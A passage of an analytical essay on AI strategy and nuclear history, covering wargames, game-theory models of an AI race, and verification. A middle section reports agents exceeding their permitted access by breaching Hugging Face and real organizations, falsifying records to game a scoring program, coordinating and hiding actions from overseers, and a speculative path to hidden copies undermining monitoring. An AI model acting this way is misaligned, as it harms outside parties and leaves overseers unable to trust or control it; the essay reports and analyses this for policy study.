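| Viral Uplift | Biological threat made worse by AI | 10 | 26% |
| Intelligence Rising | Multi-year race among countries and companies | 43 | 7% |

Thousands of sessions would narrow these ranges, but they would still measure how players behave, and a player who recommends a missile strike risks very little. Real leaders may be more cautious because they could lose a city, or more reckless because they are exhausted and have been humiliated in public.

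An article in War on the Rocks argues that a game played only once or twice is most valuable for showing how and why people make decisions, so the discussion afterwards is essential. In the Two Moonshots sessions, for example, the number of aggressive recommendations would be weak evidence about the chance of war. But if the players were aggressive because they thought the first country to build AGI would stay ahead, better evidence about how long a lead would last could change their advice.

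### What the designers decide in advance

RAND's Breakwater (2026) is about instability in the US-China AI rivalry. Anyone who designs a game on this subject has to decide how much of the dispute over MAIM to settle in the rules. The losing side has an obvious reason to attack if the rules make the first superintelligence unbeatable and let every team know in advance that it is coming, but little reason if advantages are small and short-lived. Players' choices may then seem to confirm a theory that the designers wrote into the game.

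RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race formally, without human players, as a prisoner's dilemma in which the two countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Decisive new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes all make the competition worse.

Suppose that each country gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country then does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. But suppose retaliation takes 2 points from any country that sabotages. Against a rival that holds back, a country now gets 2 for sabotaging and 3 for holding back. Against a rival that sabotages, it gets −1 for sabotaging and 0 for holding back. Each country now does better by holding back, whatever the other does. Critics and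 defenders of MAIM disagree largely about the size of that penalty, so a model that assumes one should not persuade either side.

The rules for how capability grows matter just as much. Intelligence Rising's teams often reached radically transformative AI at about the same time, which is what Vaynman and Volpe expect of the major powers. But that result can come from a game's arithmetic. Suppose one team starts with 12 points of capability and another with 10. After six turns, the gap is still 2 if each team gains 2 points a turn, but about 6 if each team's capability grows by 20 percent a turn. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to work more like the second rule, with a growth rate that rises over time.

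Designers can overlook detection more easily. In Two Moonshots, American intelligence tells the players about China's program, so they do not have to discover it. In an early online session of Intelligence Rising, the player running Alphabet violated an American-led agreement and then openly admitted it. The game master thought afterwards that Alphabet could plausibly have kept the work secret, and that dice should have decided whether it did.

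A game could test detection by giving players evidence that might be wrong. Suppose one in ten suspicious chip buildups is a real bid for dominance, and intelligence agencies raise the alarm over 80 percent of real bids and 20 percent of harmless buildups. Out of 100 buildups, they would correctly flag 8 and wrongly flag 18, so an alarm would be right only 31 percent of the time. Players could receive that alarm without being told the odds. The number who recommended sabotage would be useful evidence about Arnold's fear that governments will attack harmless projects.

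Designers also choose what kind of danger players face. Mazarr expects a long series of separate threats, such as a model that causes harm on its own or a terrorist who uses AI to make a pathogen. An exercise built on his view would confront players with several limited emergencies and let them learn from each. Two Moonshots has a 12-month deadline, which makes delay seem dangerous from the start. Designers can also influence players through the responses they suggest. RAND's players discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs present, so a group that chooses a cyberattack may not have thought of one unprompted.

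### Nuclear specialists and AI specialists

In their main findings, Predd and colleagues distinguish players by what they feared and do not compare professions. That seems sensible, since a nuclear strategist who expects AGI to bring permanent dominance may have more in common with an anxious AI researcher than with Fearon. But these findings don't show whether experience in nuclear strategy makes people more cautious.

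Comparing different games does not settle the question either. The national security players in CSIS's game paid little attention to the rival's level of AI, while Intelligence Rising's players usually ended up in a race. But Intelligence Rising is built around a race and is partly meant to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI. The two games had different rules, crises and players, so nobody can tell which difference mattered.

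The obvious test would put nuclear specialists and AI specialists in separate groups and give every group the same crisis. Half the groups of each kind could read that a lead in AGI would last ten years, and the other half that it would last six months. Another article in War on the Rocks describes wargames designed like scientific experiments, with controlled variables and enough runs for statistical analysis.

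If 30 percent of groups of one kind recommended an attack and 60 percent of the other kind did, researchers would need about 42 sessions with each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. With 13 players a session, those sessions would take more than 2,000 player hours. RAND has already run enough sessions for a study of that size, but has spread them over many scenarios. Smith and colleagues say RAND intends to look for trends once it has run individual scenarios often enough.

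## Incidents with AI systems and the risk of losing control

Nuclear and AI specialists might give a president different advice in the same exercise because they make different assumptions about whether the winner of an AI race can control its AI. AI safety advocates often accuse strategists of treating AI as a weapon that its owner controls. Someone who thinks that way will ask which country will win the race and how the loser will react, but may never ask whether the winner can control what it has built.

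Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues in the online magazine Persuasion that the whole international security system assumes humans control the most dangerous weapons, and that superintelligence would end that control. In his essay *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark warns that if the United States fights China in an AGI race, "the only winners will be machines". He is criticizing the "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies seeks a clear lead in AI. One of its best-known advocates is Dario Amodei of Anthropic, so the assumption of human control is not limited to people trained in nuclear strategy.

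### Which strategists overlook control

The charge fits some strategists' writings well. Mazarr objects to MAIM partly because a country that reached superintelligence first could block any attack on it. In making this objection, Mazarr takes for granted that the system would defend its owner. Frelinger and Mueller summarize their Rideout strategy as a response to the race for first-mover advantage and to adversaries armed with AI. In both cases the danger comes from another government. Fearon and Mueller explicitly set aside AI systems with their own goals, which is more careful than overlooking them.

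Rehman, the strategist who criticized MAIM with Mueller and Mazarr, writes in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* that the nuclear field has no equivalent of the alignment problem. That problem is the difficulty of keeping an AI system's aims and actions compatible with what its owner wants. Even the doomsday machine that Cold War strategists feared was a crude device with no will of its own. Rehman also worries that an adversary could disable an AI system's restraints by feeding it false data.

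He is writing about AI connected to nuclear forces, but the point applies just as well to MAIM, whose early steps include tampering with a rival's training data. A government that sabotaged a project for fear of an escape might make an escape more likely. Rehman suggests that nuclear powers might agree to rule out some kinds of tampering.

RAND, where Rehman wrote his essay, also ran the Robot Insurgency exercise, in which players faced AI agents that nobody commanded. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) treats an AI's escape from human control as an emergency to plan for, and recommends better security for model weights and a stronger safety culture among developers.

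In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, September 2026), Gibbons applies to AI the concept of "surety", the American military's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Armed forces guard the weapons and technical systems prevent unauthorized use, whereas AI companies make their money by spreading models quickly and widely. Gibbons argues that if advanced models are as dangerous as some experts claim, they need the same surety as nuclear weapons, but doubts that this is possible. In the meantime, Gibbons wants more secure test environments and strict limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and thinks companies may have to delay releasing their most capable models.

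Gibbons also compares the president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch with a company head's power to release a model. Congress can impeach a president, and officers can refuse an illegal order, but a company head answers mainly to investors. In this comparison humans still control the weapon, because Gibbons expects the harm from a release to come mostly from people who misuse the model. The argument about surety goes beyond misuse, and its main example is an attack that no human ordered.

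### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, each a copy of a model working on a task by itself, on a set of problems called ExploitGym. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a program by exploiting a particular flaw. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

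Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but went ahead.

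OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also broke into OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster.

The agents did this to score well on a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and 93 percent of the problems mentioned on the message board were among those 198. METR found that the agents quickly worked out how to produce the correct answer to any problem but expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how an agent got its answer, so the attack gained them nothing.

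Gibbons misreads the episode in writing that the task "was not impossible after all". Many of the problems had no solution by the permitted route, and breaking into Hugging Face did not provide one. The agents' persistence is more worrying than their success, because they kept going for days after they could have submitted a passing answer.

The agents also cooperated in unplanned ways. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions, apparently as small tests of a method for fooling the scoring program. A few agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical. But of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined.

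Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board. In early July, agents overloaded the service they were using to communicate, and security staff rebuilt it without understanding the cause.

METR acknowledges limits to its account. It agreed on the questions with OpenAI beforehand, but OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report. The material was also far too much for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to analyze most of it. They noticed no lies, but could not rule them out.

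### The other incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, according to Fortune (2026). Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Paganini's *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfigured test and reports that the three models involved behaved differently once there was evidence that their targets were real.

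The third case came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had given agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters to see how much the agents could do. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of discovering the problem and found no resulting real-world harm.

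### Unauthorized action and takeover

In all three cases, AI systems acted against the intentions of the people running them, which meets the first half of the definition of loss of control. The cases mostly don't meet the second half, which requires that those people cannot readily stop the system. Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13, and OpenAI began stopping the tests once it recognized the danger on July 19. But OpenAI took 11 days to notice, and a system can do a lot in that time even if its owner could quickly switch it off.

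The incidents are also poor evidence that AI systems seek power. The agents were trying to pass tests, and METR found that when they discussed falsifying records, they aimed to fool a scoring program rather than people. AISI does not know when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Safety testing has a similar problem, because models can sometimes recognize a test.

Skeptics emphasize that the motive was ordinary. In Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, says the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was finding out what it could do, and was fairly cautious. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description for a system that was just trying very hard to complete its task. Another asked why OpenAI had not simply disconnected the machines from the internet. OpenAI's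 own evidence partly supports these readings. When the company later repeated the tests with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. That is hard to believe of the attack on Hugging Face, because the company had already reported the intrusion to the police when OpenAI came forward. AISI has no models to sell, so it lacks a commercial motive for such a stunt.

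METR's two investigators were more alarmed. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She expects that within six months agents could probably keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. Such a group might recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and eventually control its research. She thinks governments and armed forces might depend on the company's systems by then.

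Her percentage is an impression, since nobody knows how much a takeover would require. Several later steps also depend on the company continuing to hand over work without noticing anything wrong. But she is right that agents able to falsify records for a scoring program could use the same methods against human investigators. The skeptics' point about motive is also less reassuring than it seems, because a system can do serious damage while pursuing something trivial, even if it doesn't want power.

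An attacker's motive also matters less to strategists than to AI researchers, because the victim usually cannot tell what it is. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI took another five days to come forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had those five days to decide whether the United States was attacking it.

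### What nuclear scholars know about accidents

In claiming that security policy assumes human control, Miotti overlooks a large literature on how that control fails. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will occasionally fail however carefully people run them. Their parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and one failure leads to the next too fast for anyone to intervene. Adding safety devices does not always help, since each one also makes the system more complicated.

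The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan applied this theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on the fence, apparently a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake turned the same alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. In November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack got into the live American warning system, and for several minutes officers saw what looked like a massive missile launch.

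The Hugging Face attack resembles these accidents. OpenAI had separated its agents from one another, but they all fetched software from the same service, so the separation was weaker than it looked. As in 1979, a test affected real systems. The Chernobyl reactor also exploded during a safety test. Its operators had switched off the emergency cooling for the test, just as OpenAI and AISI had switched off safeguards to find out what their models could do. Sagan found that organizations often learn little from close calls because the people involved want to avoid blame. OpenAI has not said that blame was a factor, but what one of its teams saw in May did not reach the leaders who dealt with the outage in July.

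Perrow and Sagan wrote about parts that fail by chance, though, whereas AI agents can look for a way through. Suppose a test environment has three barriers, and an agent has a 1 percent chance of getting past each. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that at least one gets past all three is about 0.1 percent. If they share what they learn, the group needs only one agent to get past each barrier, and its chance of getting through all three is more than 99.9 percent. A nuclear weapon doesn't search for a way past its own locks, so surety is harder to achieve for AI than Gibbons's comparison with guarding bombs suggests.

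### A race that both sides can lose

The possibility of losing control also changes the incentives to race. Suppose two countries can each race toward superintelligence or hold back. The winner gains 10 and the loser loses 10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and if both hold back, neither gains nor loses anything. But if either country races, then with probability m the system escapes and each country loses 100.

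Against a rival that holds back, racing is worth

10(1 − m) − 100m = 10 − 110m

which is positive only if m is below about 9 percent. Against a rival that races, racing is worth −100m, while holding back is worth −10 − 90m. Racing is then always the better choice unless catastrophe is certain, because the country that holds back faces the same danger and will also lose the race if the danger does not materialize.

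| Probability of catastrophe if anyone races | Racing against a restrained rival | Racing against a racing rival | Holding back against a racing rival | How sure of the rival's restraint a country must be to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +10 | 0 | −10 | Certainty is not enough |
| 5% | +4.5 | −5 | −14.5 | Certainty is not enough |
| 10% | −1 | −10 | −19 | 90% |
| 20% | −12 | −20 | −28 | 40% |
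| 50% | −45 | −50 | −55 | 10% |

Below 9 percent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and each country is tempted to race whatever the other does. Above 9 percent, neither wants to race alone, but each will race if it expects the other to, so the problem becomes one of mutual assurance. Adding shared dangers such as misalignment to RAND's formal model of the race has a similar effect and could create conditions for cooperation.

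A strategist who leaves out m will therefore see two sides tempted to race, when the real difficulty may be that neither is confident the other will hold back. But advocates of a treaty cannot assume that fear of catastrophe will be enough to produce restraint. If the United States put m at 20 percent and China put it at 5 percent, China would race whatever the United States did, and the United States would do better to race as well, even though it thought the race was very dangerous.

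The worse a country expects losing the race to be, the surer it must be of its rival's restraint before it holds back. If losing the race were as bad as losing control, a country that put m at 20 percent would need to be 79 percent sure of that restraint, up from 40 percent. Warnings about the Conquistadors and the Aztecs therefore make cooperation harder, even among governments that take loss of control seriously.

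The result for two racing countries depends heavily on whether a second project adds risk. The table assumes that it adds none, which would be roughly true if only the first superintelligence mattered. If each project had its own independent chance of causing the catastrophe, a country facing a racing rival would do better to hold back once m exceeded 10 percent. At 20 percent, joining the race would be worth −36 and staying out −28. The July incidents do not show which assumption is right or what the value of m is. AISI's 10 runs out of 122 is about 8 percent, but that is the rate of misbehavior in one unusual test.

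Partial progress on safety can leave both countries worse off in this game. If research cut m from 20 to 5 percent while both were already racing, each country's result would improve from −20 to −5. But if both had been holding back out of fear, the same progress would tempt them to start racing, and each would end up at −5 instead of zero. Governments have still had good reason to share safety methods with a rival. In 1962 an American official, John McNaughton, publicly described the new electronic locks on US nuclear weapons, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would install something similar.

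### Threats, inspections and accident reports

A threat can reduce a government's temptation to race by lowering what it expects to gain. It does less to reassure governments about each other, unless it makes each more confident that the other has been deterred. Once an AI system has escaped, threatening its former owner achieves nothing, because the owner cannot call it back.

Threatening the system may not work either. OpenAI's test instructions warned the agents that they would fail if they used any method except the permitted one. Many responded by trying to hide what they had done. Deterrence by punishment therefore cannot be assumed to work on an agent that might avoid detection, although one test of one group of models cannot show how every AI system would react to a penalty. Deterrence by denial, which for AI agents means secure test environments and constant monitoring, looks more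 promising. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Inspections modeled on the IAEA's safeguards would probably have missed the problem, because OpenAI had diverted nothing. The chips were in the right place, running a test the company had approved.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to establish which parts of a model's training caused the misbehavior and whether the developer's remedies would work. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong wanted such researchers to have the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. The reader thought Congress should require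 this if companies did not volunteer.

Other governments need to hear about a serious accident long before anyone has found its cause. Under the 1971 Soviet-American accidents agreement, a country that lost control of a nuclear weapon had to notify the other side and try to make the weapon harmless. Each country also had to report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems if they might create a risk of nuclear war. A similar rule for AI would require governments to ask about a suspicious attack, perhaps through the new incident channel between the United States and China, before assuming that a rival had ordered it.

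The better-known precedent is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Moscow did not publicly acknowledge the Chernobyl explosion of April 26, 1986, until two days later, after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the convention that September. A country must immediately report any accident that releases radioactive material if the material may cross a border and affect another country's safety. The country must give the time, place and nature of the accident and keep sending new information. Accidents with nuclear weapons are exempt, but the five recognized nuclear powers said they would report those too.

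An AI convention could use the same test of danger to another country, but it would be harder to apply. A reactor is in one country, but in the British case a government agency in one country was running models from another, and each government might reasonably leave the report to the other. The victims may not notice the incident either. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organizations Claude broke into had not detected it, although the intrusions went back to April. Sweden could detect Soviet fallout with instruments it already had, but governments have no instrument for detecting that a foreign AI system has escaped.

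The OECD already runs a public monitor of AI incidents, and *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is its entry on the Anthropic case. The entry could appear only after Anthropic had publicly disclosed the case, so it came too late to serve as a warning. A useful duty to notify would have to start with the companies and require them to monitor their own tests closely enough to detect incidents.

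## Reviews of how AI researchers use nuclear history

Nuclear specialists who accuse AI writers of not knowing the history of deterrence, inspections and accidents usually cite a few proposals as evidence. Some of these examples support the charge, but anyone can find bad proposals in a field that produces so many. Finding out whether the problem is common would require collecting proposals by a stated rule and checking what they get wrong, which nobody seems to have done. The closest work is a literature review that chose its texts by a rule but did not check them for errors.

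### Hatz's review of 43 works

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University in Sweden identified 43 English-language articles, preprints, reports and policy briefs that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. She searched databases and the web for "artificial intelligence" together with terms such as "arms control" and "IAEA", then checked the reference lists of the works she found. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only recommended applying existing law to particular uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons.

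A review of lessons can reasonably exclude works that barely engage with nuclear history, but doing so leaves out the writers the critics complain about most. Suppose 40 of 100 proposals study a nuclear case closely, and serious errors appear in 4 of those and in 30 of the other 60. The error rate would be 34 percent overall, but a reader who saw only the first 40 would put it at 10 percent. The 43 works therefore show that some AI researchers study nuclear history seriously, but not that most do.

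Hatz sorts the works by the problem they address. The table gives one example of each, as she reports it.

| Problem area | Nuclear history studied | Lesson drawn for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | The failed American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control | Rivals will reject a plan that locks in one country's lead |
| International security and strategy | American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China | Sharing complex safety technology takes close technical cooperation and a lot of trust |
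| International institutions and agreements | The INF Treaty | Make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart |
| Domestic safety regulation | Liability law for nuclear power | Decide in advance who pays for a catastrophe, and require insurance |

Researchers, like historians, sometimes disagree about the same events. Leo Szilard, to whom Amodei has compared himself, tried before the war to persuade other physicists to keep their work on fission secret. Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, concluded that his success was limited or ambiguous. The philosopher Toby Ord emphasizes how thoroughly Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. He infers that an AI developer cannot leave safety research until just before it builds a powerful system, because rivals would be close behind. Waqar Zaidi, a historian, and Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance, argue that secrecy can also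 damage an organization's own deliberations.

Hatz's main finding is that several uses of the nuclear analogy do not depend on AI and nuclear weapons being alike, though critics often reject the analogy because the two are so different. Concepts from nuclear strategy help people describe a rivalry, including how the AI rivalry differs from the nuclear one. Nuclear history also contains warnings, and it is useful to learn that a policy that succeeded for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. Statesmen in the 1940s seriously discussed giving an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work, which makes equally radical plans for AI sound less absurd.

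This is a good answer to anyone who rejects every nuclear comparison, but it does not answer the charge of ignorance. A borrowed concept can be useful even when the technologies differ, provided the borrower understands it. Hatz's leading example of a borrowed concept is MAIM, which strategists criticized for resembling mutual assured destruction but lacking a survivable second strike.

Hatz's review also contains a sign of the gap that critics allege. Several writers it covers say that governments lack a consensus on AI risk like the one that followed Hiroshima. But others describe how Moscow rejected the American plan for international control within a few years of the bombing, which fits Röhrlich's account of how uncertain the founders of the nuclear order were.

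Hatz did not set out to collect company blogs, open letters, magazine essays or forum posts. OpenAI called for "something like an IAEA" in a blog post, and Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes in a magazine essay. Such pieces probably reach more officials than most of the 43 works in the review. The review dates from August 2025, before the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* and MIRI's draft treaty, and it excludes works written only in Chinese.

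### The charge of confusing two kinds of verification

Panda and McKeon complain that AI writers "appear to flow freely" between safeguards and arms-control verification. The claim is specific enough to test, but they give no example alongside it. They also say that AI writers usually apply the IAEA model to computing inside a single country, which they consider its proper use, so the confusion cannot be universal.

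Nuclear specialists take for granted the distinction between verifying arms-control agreements and inspecting peaceful nuclear material. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, contrasts the "trust but verify" of American-Soviet arms control with "never trust, just verify", its phrase for inspections of peaceful material.

A talk from the Center for Humane Technology is a good example of what these critics object to. The Center explains nonproliferation by saying that adversaries needed to count each other's warheads and to know whether a nuclear device was for a weapon or a power plant. The IAEA does something like the second job, but counting warheads has never been part of nonproliferation inspections. The NPT had been in force for more than 20 years before any treaty let American and Russian inspectors count warheads on each other's missiles. The Center wants the United States and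 China to verify red lines on biological weapons, hacking and self-improving AI. Correcting the history would not undermine its main recommendation, which is to build the verification technology. But a reader could wrongly conclude that one inspectorate had done both jobs and could do so again.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) does better. It describes the IAEA, the START treaties and the OPCW under the same headings, including purpose, powers and governance, which makes their differences easy to see. The IAEA has a director general and a board, while a commission of American and Russian officials oversaw START and could decide only by consensus. The paper gives the wrong date, 2023, for Russia ending inspections, but this doesn't affect the comparison. American inspectors had been absent since the pandemic began in 2020, and Russia refused to readmit them in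 August 2022. In 2023 it suspended the whole treaty.

Hatz's search would miss texts like the LessWrong post *If you can't trust, then verify*, which discusses how rivals could check what each other's computers are doing. Its model is the American inspection station outside a Soviet missile factory, where inspectors could X-ray any container large enough to hold a banned missile. This is the right precedent for an agreement between rivals. The post says the inspections lasted two decades, which is correct if the years under START are counted along with the 13 under the INF Treaty. Baker, whose lessons for AI treaties are much like what the nuclear specialists might say, also reviews nonproliferation, arms limits and test bans separately.

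The two campaign texts, from the Center and the Global Call, blur the distinction, while the three more technical texts keep it. Five texts are far too few to show how common the mistake is, but they suggest that whether writers make it depends more on their purpose, persuading the public or designing an inspection, than on whether they are nuclear specialists.

Some overlap is unavoidable for AI. Baker and colleagues give the example of states checking that powerful models are widely released only after a risk evaluation. To keep its promise to a rival, each government would have to supervise its own companies.

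In a proper test, two nuclear specialists would mark the errors in 100 randomly chosen proposals, with the authors' names removed, and say whether correcting each error would change the recommendation. If they found serious errors in 30 proposals, the true rate would probably be between 21 and 39 percent. They should also mark some work by their own colleagues, because specialists make mistakes too. In a paper included in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), for example, Panda places the bombing of Hiroshima three months after the firebombing of Tokyo, when it was almost five, but this slip doesn't suggest that he doesn't know nuclear history.

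### The Federation of American Scientists' roundtable

Panda wrote that paper for a meeting the Federation of American Scientists held in Washington on February 10, 2026. The meeting brought together more than 60 people from government, think tanks, universities, industry and philanthropy. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, also contributed. The Future of Life Institute partnered on the event and paid for it.

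The participants found the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons informative but incomplete, for much the same reasons as other critics of the analogy. They doubted that anyone could create an AI equivalent of the nonproliferation regime in one step. Several also disliked Washington's frequent references to the Manhattan Project, because the government does not build the most advanced AI systems and cannot manage them through secrecy and direct control.

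They described a "translation problem" that runs in both directions. Policymakers often know too little about current models to write precise rules, and AI developers often know too little about nuclear operations and crisis decisions to foresee how their systems would behave there. For example, one panelist said that delay can calm a nuclear crisis by giving diplomats time to talk, so software that speeds up decisions may make a crisis more dangerous. Developers might miss this because engineers normally consider faster software an improvement.

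This is the most direct testimony that both groups lack expertise, and it comes from people who work with the problem. But the Federation does not report how many participants agreed or how they knew. The developers' ignorance also concerned the use of AI in nuclear forces, and a person who doesn't know how a launch order reaches a submarine can still design a sound inspection of a data center.

The Federation drew up five policy options after the meeting, which no participant necessarily endorses:

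- set explicit limits on AI in nuclear decisions, including a ban on giving it launch authority;
- create special tests for AI used in nuclear systems, covering the people who work with it as well as the software;
- begin with less risky uses, such as maintenance, and require a new review before a tool moves to more sensitive work;
- set up regular exchanges among officials, AI developers, military operators and the national laboratories;
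- build norms and confidence gradually rather than wait for one comprehensive institution.

The preference for gradual steps is hard to reconcile with the Future of Life Institute's campaign to prohibit superintelligence, so the institute does not seem to have dictated the result.

Panda's paper shows how detailed knowledge of nuclear history can inform comparisons with AI. American aircraft collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, but analysts disagreed about whether a weapon had produced them. President Truman seems to have doubted that the Soviet Union had the bomb well after that year. People who contrast the uncertain arrival of superintelligence with the unmistakable arrival of a bomb may not know this history. A president might be even less convinced by a report that a foreign laboratory had automated its research.

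He also recommends vetting the people who operate powerful AI systems in sensitive settings, as the American military vets those with nuclear duties through its Personnel Reliability Program. One of his reasons, new to AI, is that conversations with AI systems have reportedly changed how some users behave.

Panda ends by acknowledging that specialists have argued for decades about how deterrence works, what proliferation leads to and whether anyone can control escalation. Someone writing about AI may be well informed and still take a position on those questions that some strategists reject. Lack of expertise is a convincing explanation for a writer's claim only when nuclear specialists would largely agree on how to correct it, as they would about who counts warheads.

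### What nuclear specialists know about AI

Carnegie Corporation of New York (2025) states that most nuclear experts in universities and civil society lack the technical fluency to assess how AI will affect deterrence, escalation and arms control. The foundation gives this as the reason for a two-year grant to teach them, in its description of the grant, and not as a survey finding. Nobody appears to have tested nuclear specialists on AI either.

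The grant pays the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit in California, to train 25 to 30 mid-career nuclear professionals a year. More than 100 people applied for the first 26 places, according to the institute's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026). They came from the military, civilian agencies and national laboratories, among other places. The number of applicants suggests that many specialists feel they need the training, though those who applied are presumably more interested in AI than their colleagues. In *Two Black Boxes*, written after a week with the group in the San Francisco Bay Area, Murphy (2026) urges AI developers and nuclear policymakers to build a shared understanding.

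Some nuclear specialists have had little time for AI. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Vaddi recalls that when he and McGuire raised AI in the Biden administration, people who worked on nuclear weapons generally asked why they should discuss it at all. They had plenty of other problems, such as how many weapons the United States needed and how to manage delayed modernization programs. A few people do know both fields well. McGuire, for example, moved into technology policy before Vaddi did and went on to work on chips.

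The training may not cover the question that matters most for MAIM or a treaty on superintelligence, which is whether AI systems will soon automate AI research. Strategists and MAIM's proponents disagree about this more than any other question. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator* introduces the program by describing AI in early warning, decision support and other military systems. A graduate could become expert in all of these and still have no view on whether AI research will soon be automated.

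### Bringing the two groups together

Panda and McKeon propose an "expert verification exchange" because they think the people who verify nuclear agreements and those working on AI verification need to talk more. The exchange would probably achieve the most if both groups worked on the same draft agreement. A former New START inspector would ask who escorts the inspectors, what equipment they may bring and what happens when the host declares a room off limits. An AI engineer would point out that a day's notice, which is reasonable at a missile base, would give a data center's operator enough time to stop a forbidden job and start a permitted one.

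Similar work has begun on a small scale. In April 2026, about 60 arms-control professionals, researchers and students worked with data on past agreements at a two-day research sprint on AI governance. One result was *Trust but Quantify*, in which Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) try to measure how intensive the verification in different agreements is. With such a measure, drafters of an AI treaty could specify how much access they wanted instead of asking for something "like the IAEA".

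AI specialists such as the Harris brothers have also gone to the negotiators themselves. The brothers, physicists who ran a startup before they turned to AI risk, had no background in national security when they began advising the government. Jeremie Harris told Shapira that a treaty with China is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. He is right that ratification is hard, since it takes a two-thirds vote. But in 1972 Nixon signed the first limits on Soviet and American offensive missiles as an interim agreement rather than a treaty, and ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress approved it.
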